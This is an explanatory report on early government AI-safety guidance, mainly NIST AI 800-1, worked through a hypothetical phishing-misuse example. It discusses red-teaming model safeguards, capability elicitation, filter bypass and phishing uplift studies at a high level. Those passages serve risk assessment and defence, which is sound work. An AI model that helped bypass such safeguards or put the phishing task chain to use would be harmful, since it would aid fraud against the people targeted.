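# Guidance from government AI institutes as early standards: NIST AI 800-1, Japan's two guides and the 2024 joint statement on risk assessment

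## What are these documents, and what would make one a proto-standard?

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models or publishes technical guidance on how to test them. The first two date from November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety. TIME reports that the British and American governments each announced an institute then to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the newest models. Other governments soon did the same. Since 2024 the institutes have published a handful of documents, some of them jointly, on how to assess the risks of advanced AI.

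All of these documents are voluntary, but they may still be influential because companies have little else to follow. As late as January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A company that wants to know what a competent risk assessment looks like may well use one of the institutes' texts. If enough companies follow the same one, it starts to work like a standard, whatever its official status. Which text they choose matters a lot if the texts disagree.

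### The three publishers

The American institute is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged the centre that month with developing guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, and with helping industry to develop voluntary standards.

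By November 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The wording matches an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" in federal agencies. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described the order's effects at NASA that October. All three names refer to the same body, which this report calls "the US institute".

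Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Japanese institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) describes itself as more a coordinating office than a laboratory. Ten ministries and agencies and five research and technical organisations cooperate in it, and much of the secretariat is on loan from companies and ministries. The institute says it does no research and development of its own, but it does have a standards team. It had also worked with the Americans before either of its guides came out. In April 2024 it released the first of two "crosswalks", tables that match NIST's general AI risk framework against Japan's AI guidelines for business.

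The third publisher is a group whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding document is a statement of intent that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy also signed, but the last place in the group went to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute in the chair, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the group took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In this report, "the Network" means the group under either name.

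These ten members differ in size and form. According to the Japanese overview from January 2025, the British institute had about 100 people, the EU's AI Office about 60 and the US institute about 30. The AI Office is also responsible for AI law, while Singapore's institute is a university centre. China is not a member, as TIME noted at the launch, so agreement within the Network falls short of agreement among all the countries that build advanced models.

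### The documents

Six texts matter most. The oldest is NIST AI 800-1, which covers the deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Its latest version is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The accompanying notice, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, identifies model developers as the main audience. Japan's two guides are broader in scope. One covers what to check in an AI system, and the other covers red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an attacker.

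The Network's first joint text on the subject is a short statement on risk assessment. NIST summarises it in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from November 2024. The two documents from 2026 are narrower and more technical, and both concern automated evaluation, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. NIST AI 800-2 came first, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it.

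| Document | Publisher | First issued | Status | Latest version | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse risk | US institute | July 2024 | Draft; second comment period closed 15 March 2025 | Second public draft, 15 January 2025 | Developers of dual-use foundation models |
| Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | Japan AI Safety Institute | 18 September 2024 | Published guide | Version 1.01 as of January 2025, with an update due that March | Businesses that develop or provide AI systems |
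| Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety | Japan AI Safety Institute | 25 September 2024 | Published guide | Version 1.00 as of January 2025, with an update due that March | Businesses that develop or provide AI systems |
| Joint statement on risk assessment | The Network | 20 November 2024 | Agreed statement | November 2024 | Chiefly the members themselves |
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations | US institute | 30 January 2026 | Draft; comment period closed 31 March 2026 | Initial public draft | Technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems |
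| Best practice document on automated evaluation | The Network | July 2026 | Published best practice | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators, who test models for governments and businesses |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, which the US institute opened for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task.

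Some of the differences between these texts will reflect their different audiences, shown in the last column of the table, rather than disagreements about AI risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model, for example, needs different advice from an outside firm running a set of test questions on it.

### Guidance, best practice, standard, law

People use "standard" loosely in this area. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute lists "creating standards" among its roles, although its main publications of 2024 were guides. This section therefore distinguishes four things.

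Guidance is a published recommendation that no one has to follow. The US institute presents AI 800-1, for example, as "voluntary guidelines". The draft cites Executive Order 14110, which never required companies to follow the guidelines and which President Trump revoked days after the draft came out.

Best practice is guidance presented as the best method known. The label adds no authority, and sometimes it doesn't signal much extra confidence in the method either. NIST calls the contents of AI 800-2 "preliminary best practices", and its notice invited commenters to distinguish existing best practices from emerging ones.

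In the strict sense, a standard is a document that gives requirements or methods for repeated use and that a recognised body has adopted by a set procedure. It is usually called a "consensus standard" when that procedure rests on broad agreement among the parties concerned. ANSI's *US launches international AI safety network with global partners* (2024) notes that SC 42 has been the leading international committee for AI since 2017. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

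ISO and IEC adopt standards through a slow and fairly formal process. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Work on a new standard starts only if enough members vote for the proposal and promise to provide experts. Those experts write a working draft, the committee comments on it until there is broad agreement, and the national bodies then vote on a full draft. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process commonly takes about three years, and the members must review the published standard at least every five years.

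For AI 800-1, by contrast, the US institute wrote a draft, invited comments and then decided for itself what to change, without giving outsiders a vote. The Network comes closer to the ISO model because its members have to agree with each other, but those members are ten government bodies with no published voting rule like ISO's.

A legal requirement, by contrast, binds people whether or not they agree with it, and a regulator or court can enforce it. A technical recommendation can acquire legal force without anyone voting to adopt it as a standard. For example, the Network's best practice document points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that the test is sound in itself, its results carry over to real conditions, and someone else could repeat it. Companies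 choose whether to sign the code, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is law.

### Four tests of a proto-standard

A proto-standard is guidance that others have begun to use as if it were a standard, or that supplies the text for a formal one. Four tests help to recognise a proto-standard.

1. It is specific enough for someone to check compliance.
2. Someone maintains it.
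3. Others cite or apply it.
4. Its text feeds a formal standard.

A lot of guidance is not specific enough. AI 800-1 sets seven objectives for developers and, under each, offers practices as "non-exhaustive examples" of how to meet it in a way the organisation itself finds appropriate and proportionate. An auditor would probably struggle to fail anyone on those terms. The Network's best practice document is more specific in places. For example, it recommends that evaluators who adjust a test protocol between runs document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and an outsider can check the file to see whether they did.

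Vague guidance is hard to check, though there is a decent argument for keeping it vague for now. AI 800-1 acknowledges that the best ways of measuring dangerous capabilities "remain in flux", and that some of its objectives may be out of reach given the state of the science. A precise requirement based on a poor measurement could do more harm than a loose one, because companies would optimise for the measurement. If that is right, as it may well be, it is a reason for not having a standard yet.

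Maintenance matters because advice on testing AI goes out of date quickly. NIST has long maintained guidance on other subjects, and MeriTalk reports that it plans to adapt SP 800-61, its core guidance on responding to computer security incidents, to cover incidents that involve AI. Japan's institute scheduled revisions of both its guides within about six months of publishing them, and planned research on extending them to models that handle more than text. To pass this test, a document needs an owner who keeps revising it, so even a promising draft fails if it is left untouched after its comment period.

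Citing a document takes much less effort than applying it. The Network's best practice document cites AI 800-2 repeatedly and takes three design principles from it: comparability, external validity and cost control. This is real uptake of a text that was still an initial draft, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because the US institute belongs to the Network. Better evidence would be a company or testing firm that took no part in the drafting, followed the practices and published what it did.

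NIST has set up a channel for feeding work into formal standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group in the agency's consortium of outside organisations that will write "zero drafts", early texts of standards on AI testing, for submission to the standards process led by the private sector. This channel proves little about whether any particular document has fed a formal standard. Showing that would require tracing wording or a method that began in an institute's guidance to a standards committee's draft.

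Use by others and a path into a formal standard are part of the definition, so a text that has neither is guidance, however well written. Specificity and maintenance affect whether that use means anything. For example, any company could truthfully claim to follow a text that rules nothing out.

### Four levels of convergence

Whether the documents converge is a separate question from whether anyone uses them. The part of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) reproduced in the launch fact sheet includes the phrase "interoperable principles and best practices". Practices can be interoperable without being identical, so this report uses a scale with four levels of agreement. The scale was made for this report and has no official standing.

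1. Vocabulary: the documents use the same words for the same things. What the Network calls "capability elicitation", adjusting prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can really do, is "performance optimisation" in AI 800-2.
2. Principles: they name the same general aims. All ten members of the Network agreed in 2024 that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.
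3. Procedures: they recommend the same steps. AI 800-2 and the Network's best practice document both go from setting objectives to choosing tests to running them, but AI 800-2 continues to the analysis of results, and the Network leaves their interpretation out.
4. Results: institutes that test the same model get the same answer. In the Network's first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the testers found that small differences of method could affect the results.

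The levels run roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve. Ten governments can agree on six adjectives quickly, whereas matching test results takes shared software, shared settings and a lot of patient checking. But a level does not necessarily depend on the one below it. In the elicitation example, two documents use different words for much the same activity, which is only a minor inconvenience for readers. It is worse if two institutes both promise "reproducible" assessments and then get different scores from the same model, because their shared vocabulary hides the problem.

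The practical benefit also depends on results. According to the launch fact sheet, one purpose of the Network is to spare its members duplicated effort. A government can skip a test that another has already run only if it has reason to think its own test would have given the same result.

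## What does NIST AI 800-1 ask a model developer to do?

NIST AI 800-1 describes how a company that builds a large general-purpose model can keep people from using it to cause serious harm. The work starts before the company trains the model and continues after release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second public draft lists seven objectives for the company: identify the risk of misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell others about these practices.

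### Scope

The draft covers only deliberate misuse. The institute's examples include weapons development, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent, so the guidelines apply to harms that are already happening as well as possible future ones. The draft excludes accidents, but in the appendix on chemical and biological risk the institute suggests that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. Smaller specialised models are also excluded, though the institute acknowledges that people can misuse many of those too.

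A model with dangerous capabilities stays within the scope of the guidelines even if its developer has added safeguards that keep ordinary users from reaching those capabilities. Otherwise a company could avoid the guidelines by adding a filter, whether or not the filter worked.

NIST AI 800-1 asks the developer to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools. If criminals can do something just as well with a search engine, a model that helps them do it adds little marginal risk, even if its output looks alarming.

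NIST AI 800-1 is mainly for initial developers, the companies that first build a model. They know most about its design, can act early, and control how it first reaches other people. The document also includes shorter suggestions for cloud providers, sites that host models, companies that build applications, outside evaluators and government agencies, among others.

### The four-part format

Each objective is an outcome to aim for, and comes with practices, which are suggested ways to achieve it. The draft has twenty practices in total. Each practice has recommendations on how to do it well, followed by a list of documentation, meaning records that could show an outsider whether the developer did it. For example, Practice 1.2 is to create threat profiles. One recommendation is to use real data, case studies or expert opinion. The documentation includes the list of profiles and an explanation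 of how the developer selected them.

A developer may replace any practice with an alternative. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers who do so keep similar records and explain why the alternative works at least as well. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in British corporate governance, except that no one has a right to the developer's explanation.

### Objective 1: identify the risk

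Phishing is a convenient example for working through the objectives because it is common and researchers have measured it. It means sending a message disguised as a legitimate one to get the recipient to click on a link or give away a password. In this example, an imaginary developer is planning a new model and wants to know how much it would help criminals with phishing. The developer's numbers are also made up.

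There is no model to test at this stage, so under Practice 1.1 the developer looks at proxy models, meaning those already in use that may have similar capabilities. The developer gathers evidence on how often people have misused them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards have worked. The institute recommends giving priority to proxies that many people have used and studied.

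The method is weakest when a developer's model is far ahead of everything on the market, which is also when a good forecast would be most useful. To compensate, the institute says that if a forecast is uncertain and includes a capability that would need stronger mitigations, the developer should consider testing more often during development and planning more mitigations.

Practice 1.2 turns the forecast into threat profiles. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, for which task, in what way and with what harm. The phishing profile could look like this:

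- Actor: a small criminal group with little technical skill.
- Tasks: choose a company, find out about its staff, write convincing messages, get them past the email filter, collect passwords and use them to steal money.
- Role of the model: a lot of help with research and writing, and much less with email filters or moving stolen money.
- Harm: financial loss for the company and exposure of its customers' data.

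If an intelligence service could use the same capability, the developer would need a separate profile for the service. Its aims and resources are different, so the same safeguards may not stop it.

Listing the tasks separately also helps prevent the common mistake of overestimating the harm a model could add because it does one task well. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. If the group's main obstacle is moving the money without getting caught, better emails will lead to less additional theft than you would expect from the quality of the writing.

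For each profile, Practice 1.3 then calls for an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate should account for the number of possible attackers, their motives, the tools they already have and the defences they would meet. The suggested records include a comparison of the developer's past predictions with what happened with proxy models, where the information is available. This might be the most useful record in the draft, because after a few releases it would show whether the developer's risk forecasts are accurate.

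### A marginal-risk sum

A simple sum makes the idea of marginal risk concrete:

marginal risk = attempts × change in success rate × harm per success

Suppose that criminals of this kind send 100,000 phishing messages a year, and each success costs the victim $2,000. Without the new model, 1% of the messages succeed, and with it 1.5% would. The marginal risk is 100,000 × 0.005 × $2,000, or $1 million a year. Total harm would be $3 million a year, but $2 million of that would happen without the model. The formula and the numbers are illustrations and don't come from NIST.

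The appendix on cyber risk in NIST AI 800-1 includes a worked example. It starts from a baseline, the harm that a whole category of attack already does. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of attackers' time, they can carry out 25% more attacks, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, so the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

In the phishing case, that effect alone would add $500,000 a year to the $2 million baseline. If the model both saves time and raises the success rate, there are 125,000 attempts and 1.5% of them succeed. Total harm is $3.75 million, or $1.75 million above the baseline. That increase is larger than the sum of the two separate effects ($1.5 million) because the additional attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

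The simple sum holds the number of attempts fixed, so it gives too low a figure whenever a model makes attacks cheaper. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways a model can increase cyber harm. "Automation" lets each attacker do more, "attainment" makes attacks succeed more often, and "accessibility" brings in new attackers. The simple sum captures only attainment. Even the fuller version assumes that effects grow in proportion, and the institute warns that they may not. For example, additional targets may be harder to fool than existing ones, or cheap attacks may attract many new criminals.

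For rare and very damaging events, the institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. An attack that would cost $10 billion and becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely in a given year would count as $10 million. (These numbers are invented too.)

The answer also depends a lot on the comparison. The institute cites *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024), a study of 101 participants in four groups. Of those who got arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those who got emails from human experts and 54% of those who got emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help. AI therefore raised the click rate by 42 percentage points over arbitrary phishing but did not improve on the expert's rate, though it presumably saved the expert's time. With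 about 25 people in each group, these percentages are rough, but the gap between the two comparisons is large. For the unskilled group in the threat profile, arbitrary phishing is the more realistic baseline.

The baseline for marginal risk also includes existing AI models, since attackers already have them. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases can add up over many. If ten developers in turn release models, each slightly better at phishing than the last, every one of them can honestly report a small marginal risk while the total harm keeps growing. Developers are supposed to update their estimates when the surrounding situation changes, which helps a bit, but the draft sets no fixed starting point for the baseline.

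Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do this kind of calculation properly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage, and compared each model with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. For one model, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A developer that makes a much cruder calculation should probably use it only to estimate the rough size of the risk and find which assumption matters most.

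### Objectives 2 and 3: plan, and protect the model

Under Practice 2.1, the developer matches each capability it expects with the mitigations that capability would require. An appendix lists possible mitigations, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, blocking suspicious users, releasing the model in stages and, if nothing else is enough, delaying development. In the phishing case, the developer might decide that a model no better than its proxies needs only routine monitoring. If the model can research targets and run a campaign by itself, the plan might limit that feature to verified customers.

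Murray and colleagues object to company policies that base mitigations on capabilities without measuring the risk itself. They argue that no one can then know how far a mitigation reduces the risk or whether it is enough. This objection applies less to AI 800-1 than to a policy built only on capability thresholds, because AI 800-1 asks developers to estimate the risk at the start and again once safeguards are in place. But the institute accepts qualitative estimates, which make it hard to tell whether a risk has fallen by a tenth or by half.

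The plan also involves risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation has decided in advance to accept. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that "organizational risk tolerances" may reflect legal and regulatory obligations, but it lets the developer set the level. It lists an increase in expected benefits among the factors that can change the tolerance. Weighing harms against benefits is normal, and a model that helps a million people may well justify some additional phishing. But the developer gets much of the benefit while other people suffer most of the harm, so its tolerance is likely to be higher than theirs.

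Practice 2.2 adds an organisational plan with staff, money and timelines. Its documentation includes concrete steps to take if later tests show that the mitigations are inadequate. A company that writes these steps down early will find it harder to justify skipping them just before a launch.

Objective 3, whose title includes the words "if necessary", is about keeping outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing the model. The most valuable target is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The draft treats bypassing a filter through an ordinary account as a matter for red teaming, not as unauthorised access.

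Practice 3.2 contains some of the firmest language in the document. A company should develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If it learns that the risk has increased, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. "Sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, but few other passages call for a developer to stop work.

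The phishing profile alone probably wouldn't justify expensive security. If criminals can download other models that write phishing emails almost as well, a stolen copy of this one gives them little. A profile involving biological weapons could justify that expense for the same model. The developer has only one set of weights to protect, so the most dangerous profile on its list determines how much security it needs.

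### Objective 4: measure the risk

Once a model exists, the developer can replace some forecasts with tests. Under Practice 4.1, the developer should test the model's capabilities during training, after training and again when the model is part of a product. It can start with cheap automated tests, and may not need to go further if they indicate that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests.

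Testing only works if it brings out the model's full capabilities. A model can fail a test because someone wrote a poor prompt or withheld a tool that any attacker would have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends capability elicitation, which can go as far as adding software around the model or training it further on the task. Attackers may still put in more effort than the testers can, and the developer should allow for the difference when it interprets the results. The developer should also keep test questions out of the training data so that the model can't recall the answers.

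NIST added Appendix C in the second draft to make the guidelines easier to act on. It sets out the choices in designing a test, and the right-hand column below applies them to phishing.

| Choice | Options in Appendix C | One possible phishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Questions alone; questions with tools; a computer environment; exchanges with people; physical equipment; a simulation | People read emails that the model helped to write |
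| Grading | A known right answer; an expert or another AI system with a scoring guide; a measurable effect on the environment | Readers score each email on a fixed scale |
| Model involvement | The model does the whole task, or a person does it with the model's help | A novice writes the emails with the model |
| Type of conclusion | Absolute performance on a realistic task, or performance relative to another model or to people | Comparison with emails by human experts |
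| Closeness to the real misuse | Close match; safe substitute; one step of the task; a task needing similar skills; a simpler task | Readers know that the emails are simulated |

How useful a result is depends largely on how closely the test resembles real misuse. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the one in the table. They asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing emails containing up to four levels of detail about the reader's workplace. With each additional level, the odds that someone chose "open the link" rose by 28%. But the participants knew that the messages were fake and that the links didn't work. Francia and colleagues accepted this limit because a field test would have meant sending highly personal deceptive emails to real workplaces. They contrast their survey with an experiment by Czybik and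 colleagues, who sent AI-written phishing emails to about 7,700 people and counted actual clicks.

In Appendix C's terms, the field experiment closely matches the misuse, while the survey is closer to a task that requires similar skills. A developer could reasonably use a survey like this to compare two models, but couldn't use the 28% to calculate marginal risk, because that calculation requires the change in the success rate of real attacks.

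Simple tests are better at ruling out a risk than at confirming one. If a model can't write a believable one-line message from a colleague, it is unlikely to manage a whole phishing campaign, so the developer can set that worry aside. Success on the same test shows very little about whether the model could run a campaign. Comparisons with proxy models are often more informative. If a new model does clearly worse on a test relevant to the misuse than a model that has been widely used for a year without much harm, that is fairly good evidence that the new model won't make matters much worse.

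Practice 4.2 covers red teaming of the safeguards. A capability test shows what the model could do for a criminal, and the red team checks whether a criminal could get the model to do it despite the safeguards. The team needs a clear goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. In the phishing case, the goal might be to get twenty usable messages from the protected model in one day through an ordinary account.

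The U.S. AI Safety Institute devotes much of its advice here to making the attack strong enough. The red team should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would, and it should include people with relevant expertise whose interests don't conflict with the goal. If the team still has less time or skill than real attackers, the developer can compensate by making the job easier, such as by giving the team more access or dividing the task into parts. A failed attack gives the developer some reason for confidence if the red team worked under generous conditions, but almost none if it had only an afternoon and no budget.

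### Objective 5: decide whether to release

The developer then puts its safeguards in place and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite them. Suppose the tests support the earlier estimate of $1 million a year, and the red team's results suggest the safeguards would deny criminals 60% of the benefit. The residual risk is then $400,000 a year.

Practice 5.3 recommends considering a margin of safety to cover the difference between the risk a company measures before release and the risk the model really poses. After a release, attackers keep learning how to get more out of a model and how to get around its safeguards. The institute suggests a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks, but gives no formula. Our developer doubles its estimate to $800,000. If its tolerance for this threat profile is $1 million a year, it can go ahead.

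But if it had started from the fuller estimate of $1.75 million, which includes the additional attempts, the same steps would have given a residual risk of $700,000. Doubling that gives $1.4 million, which is over the limit. Both calculations are compatible with the draft, but they lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

A developer that can't manage the risk adequately should decide whether to change or delay the release. It could add safeguards, spend more time estimating the risk or begin with a smaller group of users. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also favours releases that produce real-world evidence without creating much risk. For example, a developer could start with a few hundred business customers and monitor how they use the model. Publishing the weights in stages is harder because, as the institute points out, the developer has very little ability to withdraw copies once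 they are widely available or to stop people from modifying them.

### Objectives 6 and 7: watch for misuse, and disclose

Objective 6 begins with monitoring. Developers can use automated tools to scan for suspicious use and have people check what the tools find. This saves money and exposes less of users' private data to human reviewers. The developer in our example might look for accounts that produce hundreds of similar emails addressed to named employees. Some of those accounts will belong to security firms, which write fake phishing messages to train their clients' staff, and a filter strict enough to stop every criminal would probably block these firms too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in the cyber appendix that malicious and legitimate requests can look alike without more context.

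The developer also needs a plan for responding to misuse, perhaps with drills for urgent cases, and a safe way for employees and the public to report problems. Two practices are meant to bring in outside help. A safe harbour is a public promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they look for flaws in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. A bounty programme pays people who find flaws. Bounties are already used in software security, and they would suit the phishing case well because a way past the filter is easy to demonstrate.

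A safe harbour costs a company little money, though the company gives up some control. Without one, a researcher who shows that a model will write phishing emails has probably broken the developer's terms of service, and may decide that publishing isn't worth the risk. If so, the developer may not learn about the flaw until criminals exploit it.

Objective 7 calls for regular public reports on how the developer assesses and manages misuse. The reports should describe its tests and results, its safeguards and any training data relevant to the risk, with updates for each major new version. Practice 7.2 recommends sharing detailed records, including threat profiles, with other developers and companies in the supply chain so that not everyone has to write them from scratch. Practice 7.3 says a developer should report actual incidents to outside databases and other developers in a standard format.

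NIST AI 800-1 recommends that a company disclose as much detail about its safeguards as it can without making the safeguards ineffective or endangering the public. A report that explained exactly how a phishing filter works, for example, would help people evade it. The company judges how much it can safely disclose, and it has commercial reasons to disclose less. It also decides which kinds of misuse events it will report.

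### The appendices on particular dangers

Two long appendices apply the objectives, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyberattacks. They differ largely because of the evidence available for each.

Chemical and biological attacks have been rare, so developers have little history from which to estimate a baseline. They also lack information that governments hold about who might attempt one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends that developers and government agencies cooperate closely, with developers contributing knowledge of their models and agencies knowledge of the threats. Developers usually can't test the real misuse, so they rely on harmless substitutes and on uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. The institute advises them to look at the best performers as well as the average, because one unusually successful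 participant may indicate a serious risk. It also advises them to be cautious when test results conflict, and to think carefully before publishing detailed scenarios or findings.

Cyberattacks, by contrast, are frequent, and many organisations publish figures on what they cost. Testers can also try a model on realistic, isolated computer systems. Automated tests are less mature for social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. For models that are very good at finding software flaws, the institute suggests giving defenders access first so that they can fix the flaws. It acknowledges that this has limits, because many organisations are slow to install updates and some old systems can no longer receive them.

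### Decisions left to the developer

The draft has no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. A developer chooses its own tolerance and margin of safety, and decides whether the remaining risk fits within them. In the phishing case, two companies could both follow the guidelines, keep perfect records and get identical test results, yet the one with a tolerance of $500,000 a year would hold back a model that the one with a tolerance of $1 million would release.

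There are good reasons not to set thresholds. The case for loose guidance while measurement is poor applies here too. As the phishing calculation shows, a developer could get under a fixed dollar limit just by leaving out the effect on the number of attempts. A limit would also have to cover harms as different as stolen money and an epidemic. Still, how much danger the public should bear is a political choice that better measurement won't settle, and leaving it to the developer gives the decision to the party with the most to gain from a release.

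Documentation is the main check on that discretion. Under Practice 5.3, the developer should record its basis for concluding that a release was within its tolerance. An outsider with these records could compare companies' tolerances. Practice 7.2 recommends sharing records at this level of detail with other developers and supply-chain partners "as appropriate". For the public report, the guidance recommends only "relevant details" of how the company makes its decisions.

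## How did public comment change the NIST draft, and what is its status?

The first draft of AI 800-1, published in July 2024, gave developers slightly less discretion than the second. Under Practice 2.1, a developer was to identify "a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", set a threshold for each threat profile and record it. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute replaced this with advice to match mitigations to expected capabilities. A developer still compares the remaining risk with its tolerance before a release, but none of the practices now includes setting a written limit for each threat.

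Between the drafts, the institute received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. In January 2025, NIST listed five key updates: more detail on evaluation, appendices on particular dangers, more emphasis on marginal risk, better treatment of open models, and advice for organisations other than developers. The list did not include the change to Practice 2.1.

### The two drafts compared

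The second draft is much longer than the first, which ended on page 19, excluding notes. The second draft's cyber appendix begins on page 47.

Some of the added text covers organisations that don't build foundation models. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that other parties had important roles, "but they are not the focus of this document". The second draft has a section for eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores, academics, government agencies and ordinary users. For example, sites that host models can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and users can report incidents to the police or to incident databases. Most of this advice describes what each group "can" do, so it doesn't assign responsibility when several groups could have prevented the same harm.

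The first draft included the idea of marginal risk but not the term. Practice 1.2 included a comparison between the model's help and the other tools an attacker already has. In the second draft, the institute named the idea and moved it into the definition of scope, so that it applies to the whole document.

The institute added a few suggestions for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, such as keeping a channel for reports of misuse and working with hosting sites against copies that people have modified to cause harm. It also added that organisations can meet the objectives in a way they consider proportionate. But it dropped the first draft's recommendation to consider other ways of spotting misuse when attackers run a model on their own computers. Detecting such misuse is the main monitoring problem with open models, and the broader advice to track incidents with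 other organisations is a weaker substitute.

The guidance on evaluation became more practical. Both drafts call for describing each test in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, but only the second gives examples of what to include: data collection and preparation, prompts, model settings and any AI system used as a grader. The second draft also adds a table of test designs and appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

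The institute weakened several other passages in the process.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Increase access only when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling the release | If the risk can't be adequately managed, decide whether to change or delay the release |
| Models that available safeguards can't protect | Change the development plan, or don't develop the model at all | Change the development plan, including by delaying development if necessary |
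| Red teams | Rely on external experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer | Treat independence as one of several factors in choosing the team |
| Detailed records | Share them with independent recipients who have the power to hold the developer to account | Share them with other developers and supply-chain partners, as appropriate |

The second draft adds a record that compares past risk predictions with what happened to proxy models, and it keeps the advice to halt development when the risk of theft is too high. Still, it is less restrictive than the first draft for a company that wants to release a risky model.

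### Objections to the first draft

NIST credits the commenters as a group and doesn't link any change to a particular comment. Even when an edit matches an earlier request, this doesn't prove that the request caused it, especially as several commenters asked for the same things.

The most basic objection was that the science wasn't ready. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from a software and information trade association with nearly 400 member companies, argued that there was not yet technical guidance for achieving the draft's objectives. SIIA wanted the institute to provide that guidance for each practice or label the practice "aspirational". The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, similarly pointed out that the draft listed seven unsolved problems in managing risk and then recommended practices as if solutions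 were available. It would have preferred a call for research.

The second draft only partly met this objection. The institute added the material on test design, advised developers to allow for the immaturity of some measurements, and acknowledged in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully. But it did not label any practices as aspirational, and it even changed its definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome". This seems like a missed opportunity, because labels would have helped auditors identify which practices a competent company could already carry out, though some companies would probably have treated "aspirational" as permission to skip a practice.

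Both groups also objected to the focus on initial developers. The AI Alliance gave the example of a model that summarises text. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, and the company that deploys the model knows which it is doing. The new supply chain section largely addresses this objection, although the alliance had also wanted NIST to say how to divide responsibility for evaluating risk.

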